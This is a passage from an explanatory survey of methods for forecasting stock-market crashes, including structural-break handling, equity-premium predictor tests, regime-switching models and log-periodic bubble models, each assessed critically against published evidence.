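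The best window depends on the date and size of the break, which the analyst has to estimate. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, these estimates were so poor that a method aiming for the best window generally did slightly worse than one that used only the data after the estimated break. Testing for a break in the coefficients improved the forecasts when the break was large, but when it was small, the best approach was often to skip the test and average forecasts from windows of many lengths. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, kept all the data but gave each period between breaks its own weight, which also reduced errors in simulations.

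A smaller squared error doesn't necessarily mean a better crash warning. If the mean return falls from 0.7% to 0.2% a month, the pooled estimate after 24 months is still about 0.65% on average. Its error is smaller because it varies less, but it hardly reflects the deterioration. Pooling also improves return forecasts only slightly, because the noise in returns adds 16 to every error in the table. At 24 months, pooling reduces the squared error of the forecast from 16.67 to 16.27, or by about 2%.

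### How many return predictors survived

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium, which is the stock-market return minus the short-term interest rate. Their data ended in 2005 and in some cases began in 1872. They compared each regression with a very simple rival, the average premium up to the date of the forecast:

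out-of-sample R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the regression) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

A positive out-of-sample R² means the regression beat the historical average. For annual forecasts from the ratio of dividends to prices, it was −2.06% over the whole test period and −15.14% over the last 30 years. The ratio predicted best from 1937 to 1984, but more than half of its gains came from the oil shock of 1973–1975. A regression that used almost all the predictors together had an in-sample R² of 13.81% but an out-of-sample R² of −139%, so its squared errors were about 2.4 times those of the historical average.

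A measure that combines consumption, wealth and income appeared to predict well only because it used hindsight. Its out-of-sample R² was 16.78% when the coefficients used to construct it were estimated from the full record, but fell to −4.33% when Welch and Goyal used only the data available at each date.

Critics objected that out-of-sample tests have low power: they often miss real predictability because the early forecasts rely on little data. Welch and Goyal answered that such forecasts should begin badly and improve, whereas the forecasts they tested began well and got worse. When they simulated a stable relationship between returns and the ratio of companies' book value to their market value, the regression beat the historical average in 78% of the simulations, but it lost to the average in the real data. A CUSUM test on squared errors also rejected stability for every monthly model.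 This is weaker evidence that the relationship changed, because the test also responds to changes in volatility, which are common in stock returns even when b is constant.

An early reply, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, found that predictors with significant in-sample power generally did beat the historical average once the forecaster imposed sensible restrictions. One restriction is to ignore an estimated coefficient whose sign contradicts economic theory. This reduces the damage from poor estimates, but it can't restore a relationship that has disappeared.

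*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) extended the data to the end of 2021 and added 29 newer predictors to the original 17. More than a third of the new predictors were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests. The testing was fairly lenient because it reused the data in which researchers had discovered the predictors and added only a few years.

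In an earlier version of the study, which used data to 2020, only five of the 46 predictors still forecast returns at a statistically significant level, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*. They were consumption growth in the fourth quarter, corporate accruals (the part of reported profits that companies have not received in cash), banks' credit standards, business investment relative to capital, and the Treasury-bill rate. None led to an investment strategy that significantly beat holding the market throughout. Most of the success of accruals came from the market fall of 2000–2002, so their record as a crash warning depends largely on one crash.

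*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists each predictor's coefficient in the first and second halves of its record. The rows of the next table use different forecast horizons, so coefficients can be compared only within a row.

| Predictor | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
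| Dividends to price | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.12% |
| Book value to market value | 1.02 | −0.02 | −1.35% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% |
| Credit standards | −2.20 | −1.24 | 2.61% |
| Investment to capital | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% |
| Treasury-bill rate | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.14% |

The bottom three rows show three of the five variables that survived. Their coefficients kept their sign but shrank by roughly half, so an analyst who relied on the first half of the record would have overstated their effect.

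Structural breaks are only one explanation for these results. Some predictors may have faded because investors traded on them, and others may never have worked outside the sample where they were found. A coefficient that goes from 1.02 to −0.02 is consistent with all three explanations. Forecasts that use the old coefficient fail in every case, but refitting can help only if a real relationship has changed, because new data will eventually show its new form.

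### Averaging forecasts and letting coefficients drift

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, accept that individual regressions are unstable and recommend averaging their forecasts, because the errors partly cancel if the regressions go wrong at different times and in different directions. They report that the average forecast predicted better than the historical mean return consistently over time, by statistically and economically significant margins.

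Results are weaker on later data. Yae and Luo (2023), in *Robust monitoring machine*, averaged the forecasts of 14 regressions in much the same way and tested the result on data up to 2017. The monthly out-of-sample R² was 0.50% for the test starting in 1947 and 0.14% for the one starting in 1977, but negative for tests starting in 1987 or later, reaching −0.24% for 2007–2017. Giving more weight to the regressions that had done best in the latest month raised the R² to 1.17% for the test starting in 1947 but lowered it to −1.26% for 2007–2017.

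Yae and Luo's remedy is a machine-learning model that chooses each month between the average forecast and the historical mean return. It picked the better of the two 57% of the time. Its R² was 0.57% with a starting date of 1947 and stayed positive for all the later starting dates. This is evidence that a forecaster can sometimes tell when a relationship has stopped working, although the improvement in R² over 0.50% is slight.

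An R² of 0.5% can help an investor who adjusts a portfolio every month, but it is very small for a crash warning. With that R² and monthly noise of 4 percentage points, the forecast typically differs from its average by about 0.28 points. If the expected return falls from 0.5% to 0.22%, the probability of losing more than 10% in the month rises only from 0.43% to 0.53%.

Another remedy is to let the coefficients drift. Yae and Luo cite a 2012 study by Thomas Dangl and Michael Halling in which the coefficients follow a random walk, so each can move a little every month and new returns count for more than old ones. A simple way to get a similar effect is to reduce the weight of each observation by 1% for every month of its age. In the example with a half-point shift in the mean, this gives an error of 0.24 after 24 months and 0.12 after 88, compared with 0.27 and 0.18 for pooling. The forecaster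 also doesn't need to know that a break occurred.

Discounting older data increases the error when nothing has changed. With 264 months of stable data, the 1% discount gives an error of 0.09, against 0.06 for a plain average. A discount of 5% a month adapts faster, but its estimates are so noisy that the error 24 months after the break is 0.43. The right rate depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are, and both are hard to estimate from a record with few breaks.

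In *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl try to avoid the need for a long history by refitting a neural network each month to a large number of individual stocks. Using many stocks lets them estimate the forces that stocks have in common from recent data. But they then turn those estimates into an index forecast using a regression over time with constant coefficients, so a break can still affect this final step.

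Frequent refitting has had some success over very short horizons. In *Predictable Downturns*, Davis (2018) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to forecast the next day's return on a portfolio of the ten largest US stocks. Davis refitted the model every month on the previous ten years of daily data. On days when the predicted chance of a negative return was above 55%, the return averaged 0.139 percentage points below the risk-free rate, with a standard error of 0.015 points. Past volatility and factor returns were the most useful inputs. This preliminary draft is good evidence that some losses are predictable on average, but the effect on any one day is small. If returns on those days are normally distributed with a volatility of 1%, only about 55% of them will be negative. The model also predicted downturns steadily less well over longer horizons, and not at all beyond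 two weeks.

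## Regime-switching models: clear in hindsight, late in real time

Structural breaks are lasting changes, whereas regime-switching models assume that markets return to earlier states. If they do, the crashes of 1987 and 2008 can help describe the next stressed period. Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989) set out the standard version of the model and applied it to US output after the Second World War, where it separated periods of growth from recessions.

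In a stock-market version, the market is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own distribution of returns, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another. In the example used here, returns average zero in both states, and daily volatility is 0.8% in calm and 2.5% in stress. The switching probabilities are:

| State today | Calm tomorrow | Stress tomorrow |
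|---|---|---|
| Calm | 99% | 1% |
| Stress | 5% | 95% |

Calm spells then last 100 trading days on average and stressed spells 20.

### How the filter turns returns into a probability

Analysts estimate the hidden state with a procedure now called the Hamilton filter. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, describes it as a calculation that repeats with each new observation. Suppose the estimated probability of stress this evening is 2%. The filter begins by predicting tomorrow's state from the table:

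0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.029

The market then falls 2%, and the filter compares how well each state explains the fall. In calm, it is a 2.5-sigma move, where the normal curve has a height of 0.022. In stress, it is only a 0.8-sigma move, and the height is 0.116. The fall therefore fits stress about 5.3 times as well. To update the estimate, the filter weights each height by the predicted probability of its state:

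0.029 × 0.116 / (0.029 × 0.116 + 0.971 × 0.022) = 0.14

The probability of stress is 14% after the first fall of 2%, 46% after the second, and 81% after the third. A user who waits for the probability to pass 50% gets the alarm after the market has lost about 6%.

An alarm set at a 10% stress probability would go off after the first fall. But even in a calm market, moves of 2% or more happen about three times a year, and each could set off the alarm. The direction of the move makes no difference in this example because the average return is zero in both regimes, so three rises of 2% would also give a stress probability of 81%.

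The filter's forecasts have the same weakness as GARCH forecasts made in a calm market. If the probability of stress is 2% today, the forecast for later days rises towards the long-run average of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.05), or about 17%, but never exceeds it. The chance of switching from calm to stress is 1% on every calm day, so the model can't identify which calm day comes before a crash.

The forecast becomes much more informative once the falls have happened. After the third, forecast volatility for the next day is 2.2%, up from 0.9% before the first, and the probability of a one-day fall of more than 5% has risen from about 0.07% to 1.7%.

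### Why published charts look earlier than they were

Charts in research papers often show a hindsight estimate of the state, which econometricians call the smoothed probability. The next table compares it with the real-time estimate for the same three falls. The hindsight column uses all returns up to the third fall.

| Day | Real-time probability of stress | Hindsight probability of stress |
|---|---|---|
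| Day before the falls | 2% | 50% |
| First fall | 14% | 75% |
| Second fall | 46% | 80% |
| Third fall | 81% | 81% |

A chart of the hindsight column would seem to show a 50% warning on the day before the market fell, but a user on that day would have seen 2%. The hindsight figure is higher because the later falls make it likely that the market was in stress on the first day of the fall. Since a day of stress usually follows another, the later falls also make it more likely that the stress had begun the day before.

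The two estimates usually agree. In Lee's factor study, they gave the same regime on 95.9% of days. But most days fall in the middle of a regime, when it is easy to recognize, and a crash warning depends on the few days around a switch. A filtered probability is also not a true real-time estimate if the analyst fitted the volatilities and switching probabilities to the whole record.

Some regime labels use hindsight in a less obvious way. In *Regime Discovery and Intra-Regime Return Dynamics in Global Equity Markets*, Luwang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sort days from 2000 to 2025 into normal, high and extreme regimes for 20 national stock indices. The boundaries are one and six standard deviations above the mean of a measure of how intense price swings are. The mean and standard deviation come from the full record, so the labels depend on the sample, as with the CMAX crisis indicator. That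 suits a study of how past regimes differed, but a trader in 2003 could not have calculated the labels because they require later data.

Real-time estimates contain errors even when the model is correct. Ang and Timmermann simulated a market that switched between two regimes exactly as the model assumes, then applied the filter. It tracked the regimes fairly well but missed one important switch and gave some false alarms.

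Waiting for a little more data makes regimes much easier to recognize. Since 2005, Hamilton's method has produced a US recession index that appears every quarter on the website Econbrowser and is never revised. Each value covers the previous quarter, so it uses one extra quarter of data. Hamilton reports that the index has an excellent record of matching the official recession dates, which is strong evidence that regimes can be recognized without the full data series. But a three-month wait matters more for a stock-market crash than for a recession, because the crash may be over by then.

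More data about the present can also sharpen the estimate. Qin and Qu (2026), in *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data*, fitted a two-state model to US GDP growth from 1972 to 2019. Even with hindsight, the model blurred many turning points and essentially missed the recession of the early 2000s. When they fitted the same kind of model to 30 components of GDP, it found every official recession. Some components give a much clearer signal than others, and adding them into one total hides the difference.

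Qin and Qu used 94 economic series to estimate the probability of recession in hindsight, and nearly all the probabilities were close to zero or one. Yet in a few cases the estimated start of a recession came one to three quarters after the official date, while the estimated ends matched closely. Qin and Qu suggest that downturns build gradually across industries, whereas recoveries are more synchronized. If market stress also spreads gradually, its start will be harder to date than its end.

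### What three crises reveal about the next one

Twenty-five years of daily data contain more than 6,000 returns, which is plenty for estimating volatility in a calm market. But if those years include three crises, a model has only three examples of the switch into a crisis that it is supposed to predict.

If crises arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. Given that three occurred, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 25 years gives a rate of between one crisis in about 40 years and one in about 3. The probability that a crisis begins in the next year could therefore be anywhere from 2.4% to 30%.

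The 25 years of data can't rule out a crisis rate of once in 3 years or once in 40, and the rate also affects how quickly the filter responds. Suppose the probability of stress starts at zero and the market then falls 2% a day, with the two volatilities and the 95% chance of staying in stress as before. If crises come once in 3 years, the probability of stress passes 50% after four falls, a loss of about 8%. If they come once in 40 years, it passes 50% after six falls, a loss of about 11%.

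The length of a crisis is just as uncertain. If three crises lasted 20 trading days on average, the true average could be anywhere from about 8 to 97 days. More frequent data don't help with either problem, because hourly returns from the same 25 years still contain only three crises.

### Will the next regime resemble an old one?

In the example, forecast volatility can never exceed 2.5%, however far the market falls, because the model has no worse state. A GARCH forecast has no such limit. If a new kind of crisis brings volatility of 5%, the true chance of losing more than 5% in a day is about 16%, but the regime-switching model's estimate can't rise above 2.3%.

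A severe crisis in the data can also make milder ones harder to recognize. Qin and Qu explain how this happens in models that allow the average to change between states but not the volatility. One extreme observation can pull the estimated average for the bad state so far down that a mild recession looks more like an expansion. Letting volatility differ between states reduces the problem.

Regimes can also change over time. Lee compared a regime model's parameters for 1990–2012 and 2013–2024, and a test overwhelmingly rejected the hypothesis that they had stayed the same. However, the differences were modest and looked more like gradual drift than a new set of regimes.

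The analyst also doesn't know how many regimes there are. Standard tests can't compare a one-regime model with a two-regime model, because the second regime's parameters have no meaning if only one regime exists. Ang and Timmermann recommend choosing the number on economic grounds where possible, and note that researchers often just fix it at two.

A better statistical fit doesn't guarantee more useful regimes. In the best-fitting version of Lee's three-regime model, the "crisis" regime included none of the days of the 2008 financial crisis. Another version's crisis regime included 90% of them, but that version fitted the data less well. Lee also labelled days by the level of the VIX, and these labels matched the model's on only 39.6% of days. Random labels would have matched on about 33%, since the VIX method put about a third of days in each group.

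Prices can rise during a stress regime, even a well-estimated one. For US stocks, Ang and Timmermann could not reject the hypothesis that average returns were the same in both regimes, but they overwhelmingly rejected equal volatilities. Their high-volatility regime covers 1997 to 2003, which includes both the internet boom and the crash that followed. An investor who sold shares when that regime began would have missed years of gains before the crash.

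### Tests of bear-market prediction

In *Forecasting Stock Market Recessions in the US*, Haase and Neuenkirch (2020) tested whether regime-switching models can recognize and predict bear markets in the S&P 500. They fitted a two-state model to monthly returns from 1950 to 2019. Returns averaged 1.06% a month in the bull state and −0.92% in the bear state, but the bear-state estimate had a standard error of 0.88 points, so the true average could easily be zero. Volatility was 3.2% in the bull state and 6.1% in the bear state. The model classified July 1986 to February 1987 as a bear market, although prices rose 20% over that period.

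They then repeated the exercise for October 2004 to June 2019, re-estimating the switching models each month with only the data available at the time. They compared these models with dating rules, which identify market peaks and troughs from past and later prices. Two switching models identified turning points an average of three months later than they did with the full record. A dating rule based on the length of market phases was seven months late, and marked the recoveries after the slumps of 2011 and 2015 as bear markets. The switching models also did poorly on the slumps after 2008, although one detected part of the fall in 2010.

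A simple moving-average rule classed the market as bearish whenever the average return over the past 16 months was negative. It was the earliest to detect the 2008 decline but the slowest to detect the recovery. Over the full record, it also produced many more turning points, some of them hard to explain.

Haase and Neuenkirch also used 92 economic and financial variables to forecast the next month's regime. The best forecasts were right in up to 90% of months when regimes were labeled by the switching models, and in up to 94% when they were labeled by a dating rule based on the size of price changes. These figures came mainly from almost perfect forecasts of bull markets. The fitted switching probabilities imply that the market is in the bull state about 79% of the time, so always predicting a bull market would be right in roughly four months out of five. A machine-learning classifier's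 average error also depends on how often each regime occurs, so it can change just because a test period contains more stressed days.

With the alarm threshold lowered from 50% to 25%, the best models caught 76–78% of bear-market months but gave more false alarms. They succeeded partly because volatility persists. The bear-state probability is mostly a measure of volatility, and in the full-sample tests the VIX alone explained 54% of the variation in the following month's probability.

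The models did have some economic value. Between November 2004 and May 2019, holding the S&P 500 returned 6.1% a year. A strategy that switched to Treasury bills when its forecast probability of a bear market passed 50% returned 9.36% a year and never lost as much as 10% from a peak. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by volatility, was 0.34 for holding the index, 0.47 for the moving average and 0.73 for the best multi-variable forecasting model.

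But only one of the eight multi-variable models based on the simple switching model's labels beat the moving average, although more than half of the models across all labelling methods did. Haase and Neuenkirch attribute the gains mainly to avoiding the losses of 2008 and buying back in time for the recovery, so this out-of-sample success rests largely on one bear market. The test also omitted trading costs, which were probably small because the strategies traded fewer than three times a year on average.

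Recognizing regimes in real time was no easier with daily data. Lee compared three methods with average delays of 0.2 to 18.3 days. The fastest classified 50.5% of days correctly and the slowest 53%. Labeling every day calm would have been about as accurate, since the calm regime made up 53.6% of days over the study's full record.

### Can the switching probabilities carry a warning?

Ang and Timmermann describe a version of the model in which the switching probabilities depend on other data, such as an interest-rate spread or a leading economic indicator. This version could give a warning before prices fall. Suppose the daily chance of switching from calm to stress is normally 1% but rises to 3% when lenders charge risky companies unusually high rates. The chance that stress begins within 20 days is then 18% in normal conditions and 46% when those rates are high.

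That link is hard to estimate from a handful of switches. Suppose the record contains three crises. An unrelated variable that is high one-fifth of the time has only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of being high before all three. But among 92 such variables, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one was high before all three is about 52%. An economic reason for the link is therefore stronger evidence than a good fit to three events.

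### Managing risk is easier than timing the crash

The strongest case for regime models is that they describe risk well. According to Ang and Timmermann, these models reproduce extreme returns and volatility clustering. They also capture how US and UK shares move together more closely in large falls than in large rises, which an asymmetric GARCH model could not do. Because of this pattern, holding shares in several countries protects investors less during a crash than ordinary correlations suggest.

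A late signal can still limit losses. In the example with three falls, forecast volatility rises from 0.9% to 2.2%. An investor keeping the portfolio's volatility constant would sell about 60% of its shares. If the market then fell another 20%, the portfolio would lose about 8% instead of 20%, although a rebound of 10% would earn only about 4%.

Using the same signal to time the market can be costly. Suppose the example's filter starts with a 2% probability of stress on the evening of 18 November 2026. The S&P 500's falls of 2.0% and 3.7% over the next two days raise it to 14% and then to more than 99%. An investor who took that signal as a forecast of further falls would have sold at the low.

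Recent machine-learning systems use regimes to choose between specialized forecasting models. *RegimeFolio* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) sorts days into low, medium and high volatility by comparing the VIX with its values over the past year. It trains separate models for each regime and industry, then uses their forecasts to choose a portfolio from 34 large US stocks. The paper reports a total return of 137% for 2020–2024, against 73.8% for the S&P 500, and a largest loss from a peak of 29.3%, against 41.2%. Removing the regimes lowered the Sharpe ratio from 1.17 to 0.85.

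However, the models trained on data from 2020 to 2023, so only 2024 tested them out of sample. The Covid crash and the bear market of 2022, in which Zhang and colleagues report especially strong results, were both in the training data. The results suggest that separating regimes can improve a portfolio's fit to past data, but they are weak evidence that the system would protect investors in a new crash. The system's regime label also can't anticipate a jump in volatility, because it changes only when the VIX does.

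*Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) describes a system that uses forecast errors to help set the boundary between regimes. One neural network is trained to reconstruct data from calm days. When its reconstruction error is large, the system treats the day as abnormal and sends the data to a forecasting network designed for turbulent conditions. A third component adjusts the boundary based on the accuracy of the forecasts.

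The system's one-day price forecasts for 20 US stocks had an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.80% for an earlier single model. In volatile periods, its error stayed below 0.85%, while the errors of the baseline models exceeded 1.5%. It also predicted the direction of the next day's move correctly 72% of the time, which would be exceptional for daily stock returns. These figures measure ordinary forecasting accuracy, including accuracy after turbulence has begun. A system could do well on all of them and still miss the first day of every crash, because those days are too rare to affect the averages much.

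## Bubble and tipping-point models: reading a coming crash from the price path

Bubble detectors analyze the rise in prices before a crash, whereas most of the models described so far react only after prices have begun to fall. The best-known detector is the log-periodic power law model, which the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. Unlike the other models, it gives a likely date for the end of a bubble.

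Sornette's group defines a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth in price. A price that rises 1% every month grows exponentially. If it rises 1% in the first month, 2% in the second and 3% in the third, the growth rate is itself growing, which can't last. Yan, Woodard and Sornette point out in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) that an analyst using this definition doesn't have to estimate what the asset is really worth.

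### From imitation to a price curve

*Crashes as Critical Points*, by Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, assumes two kinds of trader. Noise traders have no special information and copy the people around them. Each one adds up the positions of a few neighbours, multiplies the total by K, the strength of imitation, and adds a random number for their own opinion. They buy if the result is positive and sell if it is negative. When K is small, opinions differ and the orders mostly cancel out. As K approaches a critical value, larger and larger groups act alike, and at that value all the noise traders may sell at once.

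The other traders are rational and know the hazard rate, which is the chance of a crash in the next moment if none has happened yet. They stay in the market only if rising prices compensate them for this risk. If a crash would cut the price by 20% and has a 1% chance of coming tomorrow, the price must rise by about 0.2% on a day without a crash. As imitation strengthens, the hazard rate increases and the price must rise faster. The crash date remains random, and the critical time is only the most probable date. A bubble can also end without a crash. Yan and colleagues say this happens about a third of the time, according to preliminary work.

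These assumptions lead to a formula for the logarithm of the price:

ln p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m cos(ω ln(tc − t) − φ)

| Parameter | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| tc | The critical time, when the bubble most probably ends | Day 400 |
| A | The log price at tc | ln 100 |
| B | How far the price starts below that level (negative in a bubble) | −0.05 |
| m | How sharply growth accelerates (between 0 and 1) | 0.5 |
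| C | The size of the oscillations around the rise | 0.003 |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations shorten (unrelated to the ω in GARCH) | 6.36 |
| φ | The point in the cycle at which the oscillations start | 0 |

Without the oscillations, the price in this example is 37 when tc is 400 days away, 61 at 100 days and 78 at 25 days. Its daily growth rate at those times is 0.125%, 0.25% and 0.5%. The oscillations come from a further assumption, that traders form a hierarchy of groups within groups. The oscillations get shorter as tc approaches, with crests 375, 140, 52 and 19 days before it. The gap between crests shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time, and this factor depends only on ω.

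A curve with an adjustable starting level, upward bend and oscillation rate will fit many past run-ups, whether or not imitation caused them. The analyst also chooses the bubble's starting point. Laloux, Potters and colleagues, in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, call the procedure "rather dubious" because it fits seven parameters to noisy data and there are very few crashes to test it on.

### Why the predicted date moves

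Suppose prices follow the example curve without oscillations, and the analyst has data from 400 to 100 days before tc. A second curve has its critical time 50 days later, with m = 0.384, B = −0.139 and A higher by 0.45. Over those 300 days the two curves never differ by more than about 0.1%, far less than a stock index typically moves in one day. Even 25 days before tc, they differ by less than 3%. A few extra days of data can therefore shift the estimated critical time by weeks.

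Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found this problem in every crash they fitted. For Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the 1987 crash, the fit was over a billion times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others, and tc was among the parameters that affected the fit least. They then simulated 1,000 price series from the formula, with realistic noise. The average estimate of tc settled on the true date about 60 trading days ahead, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, a 95% interval would run from today to 120 days ahead. Real markets should be harder to predict, since they may not follow the formula.

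Supporters reply that the oscillations help to determine the date. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001), Sornette and Johansen write that the fit can "lock-in" on them. They were answering Feigenbaum's *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), which had found that the oscillations were no longer statistically significant without the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen said they would not have made a prediction so far ahead. *Critical Crashes*, an early paper on the model, likewise reports that the fit for October 1987 became reliable only about a year before the crash, and that fitted dates tend to be too late. But when Brée and colleagues left the oscillations out, the estimates of tc on real data were only slightly less precise.

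The benefit of log-periodic power-law analysis may depend on how many oscillations the data contain. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested the method on simulated data. The method reliably detected oscillations at least 5% as large as the underlying trend, but when few cycles preceded a collapse, the fitted curves explained almost none of the variation.

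Analysts now usually fit a model to many data windows and report a range of dates. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble*, did this for the bubble that peaked on 12 June 2015. For the Shenzhen index, the middle 60% of estimates ran from 9 to 24 June when they varied the end of the window, and from 5 June to 16 July when they varied its start. Both ranges contain the peak, but Shu and Zhu did the work afterwards and accepted only dates within a third of a window's length after its end. For their last window, which ended two days before the peak, that limit was 73 days. The spread between windows also may not match the true uncertainty, and Brée and colleagues think published ranges are probably too narrow.

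### The Hang Seng test

Sornette and Johansen had reported that before crashes, m falls between roughly 0.15 and 0.51 and ω between roughly 4.8 and 7.9. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, checked this on the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008. They identified 11 crashes, defined as falls of at least 25% within 60 weekdays of a one-year high, and fitted the curve to the run-up before each.

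The best fit was inside both ranges for seven of the 11 crashes. This count overstates the success, because researchers had set the ranges after seeing most of these crashes. Of the three new crashes, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, only the last had a best fit within both ranges. The predicted date for that crash was also almost exactly right, but the data window ended at the market's peak, which nobody could have identified at the time.

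The run-up to the 2000 crash shows how much the predicted date can depend on which curve is chosen. The best-fitting curve had a typical error of 711 index points and put the critical time 290 days after the peak. Another curve had an error of 744 points, only 5% more, and put the critical time nine days after the peak. This second curve was within the accepted ranges, so an analyst who considered only curves within those ranges would have reported an accurate date from a slightly worse fit.

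Brée and Joseph also tested the explanation behind the formula. If rising prices compensate traders for the risk of a crash, the expected price must rise throughout the bubble. But in 18 of 30 earlier fits, the curve fell at times. In the table's example, the curve falls at times when C exceeds about 0.0039. Later versions of the model rule out such curves, but this restriction does not by itself give good forecasts. When the Dow study described earlier imposed it, along with a range for ω, the model gave an alarm on only 65 of the 229 dates that were followed by a crash within a year, a hit rate of 28%.

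The Hang Seng test can't measure false alarms, because every run-up in it ended in a crash. Supporters had argued that false alarms were few, since all five bubbles the model identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues counted 12 falls of more than 15% within 12 weeks over that period, and only two of them were among those five crashes.

### Forecasts made in advance

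A published forecast is a better test than a fit to a known crash, if the failures are published too. Yan and colleagues describe two successes. For oil in 2008, they give an 80% interval of 17 May to 14 July, and the price peaked on 3 July. For Shanghai shares, the group published a forecast on 10 July 2009 with a 60% window of 17–27 July and an 80% window of 10 July to 10 August. The market peaked on 4 August, outside the 60% window but inside the 80% window, and the index fell 22% that month.

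Laloux and colleagues disclosed that a log-periodic analysis had wrongly predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds for the end of May 1995. One of them had bought $1 million of options that would pay out if the crash came. Supporters of the method were citing a successful forecast of the October 1997 fall in US shares, but the critics pointed out that one success in at least two attempts is not statistically significant. The two sides later disputed whether a move in the bonds could count as a crash after all. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, the critics objected to confirming the model after the event in this way.

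Sornette's group then set up a stricter test in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009). For the first round, they wrote down four forecasts and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, which would reveal any later change. They released the documents six months later, so they could neither alter the forecasts nor hide the failures.

| Asset | 60% window for the end of the bubble | What happened | The group's verdict |
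|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October–29 November 2009 | Growth stopped; an 11% fall came later | Success |
| Euro corporate bonds | 27 October 2009–16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast | Bubble already over |
| Gold | 5 November 2009–25 February 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009–16 March 2010 | A 12% fall, then a strong rebound | Partial success or failure |

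The group had not defined success beforehand, and counted either a crash or a "change of regime" as a success. The falls were also unremarkable. If a price moves at random with no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, its largest fall from a peak within six months averages about 15%.

In the second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven bubbles and predicted when four of them would end. In the third, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) predicted when 25 bubbles would end. They later gave at least 15 of these forecasts their best score and at least three their worst, using scoring they call "somewhat subjective". But at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data used. Most of the successes may therefore reflect one worldwide fall, and they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent successes would be.

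Yan and colleagues also report a formal out-of-sample test of how well their model predicts rebounds, the points at which a falling market turns up. Readers can easily mistake it for a test of crash warnings. Yan and colleagues used S&P 500 data from before 1975 to learn which fitted curves preceded rebounds, then applied the result to later years. An error diagram plots the share of rebounds missed against the share of time spent under alarm. A random alarm that is on 30% of the time misses about 70% of rebounds, and the model did much better than random alarms.

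Random alarms are a weak baseline, however. The study defines a rebound as the lowest price within 200 days on either side, so an alarm on every new 200-day low would catch all the rebounds without any model of bubbles. The results are evidence that the method finds market lows better than chance, but they do not show that it can find the start of a crash.

### Did the 2020 crash come from inside the market?

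Sornette's group calls a crash endogenous if it grows from instability inside the market rather than from an outside shock. Shu, Song and Zhu (2021), in *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market*, argue that the 2020 crash was endogenous and that the pandemic only triggered it. For each day, they fitted the curve to 125 windows of different lengths and counted how many passed their filters. For the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of US shares, the count peaked at 14 windows (11.2%) on 20 February 2020, the day after the market's top. For the S&P 500, it peaked at 20 windows (16%).

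Some signals came earlier, in a cluster that began on 13 December 2019. They are evidence that prices had been accelerating, which may have left the market more vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused the crash. Shu and colleagues reason that the model detects only endogenous bubbles, so a crash that follows a signal must be endogenous. They regard a crash without a signal as probably external. Under this rule, no crash can count against the model. They also calculated their range of crash dates using windows that ended as late as 4 March, two weeks into the fall.

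The same indicator gave another cluster of signals from 23 November to 15 December 2020. No crash followed, and the S&P 500 gained about 27% in 2021. The BIS neural network found no market signals before the Covid stress. Researchers would need evidence other than the price curve, such as data on borrowing or forced sales, to separate the two explanations. They would also need to study accelerating markets that did not crash.

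*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, 2025) has a similar problem. It fits the model to two bubbles on the Tehran stock exchange and finds values of m, about 0.46 and 0.20, that resemble those from other countries. Hosseinzadeh concludes that herding mattered more than outside shocks. But the paper also describes high inflation, a collapsing currency and a government campaign to get people to buy shares, which could also have made prices accelerate.

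### Tests for explosive prices

Econometricians have a simpler way to detect a run-up that feeds on itself. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015), Phillips, Shi and Yu test for explosive behaviour with a regression on a series y, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends:

change in y = a + b × (previous y) + error

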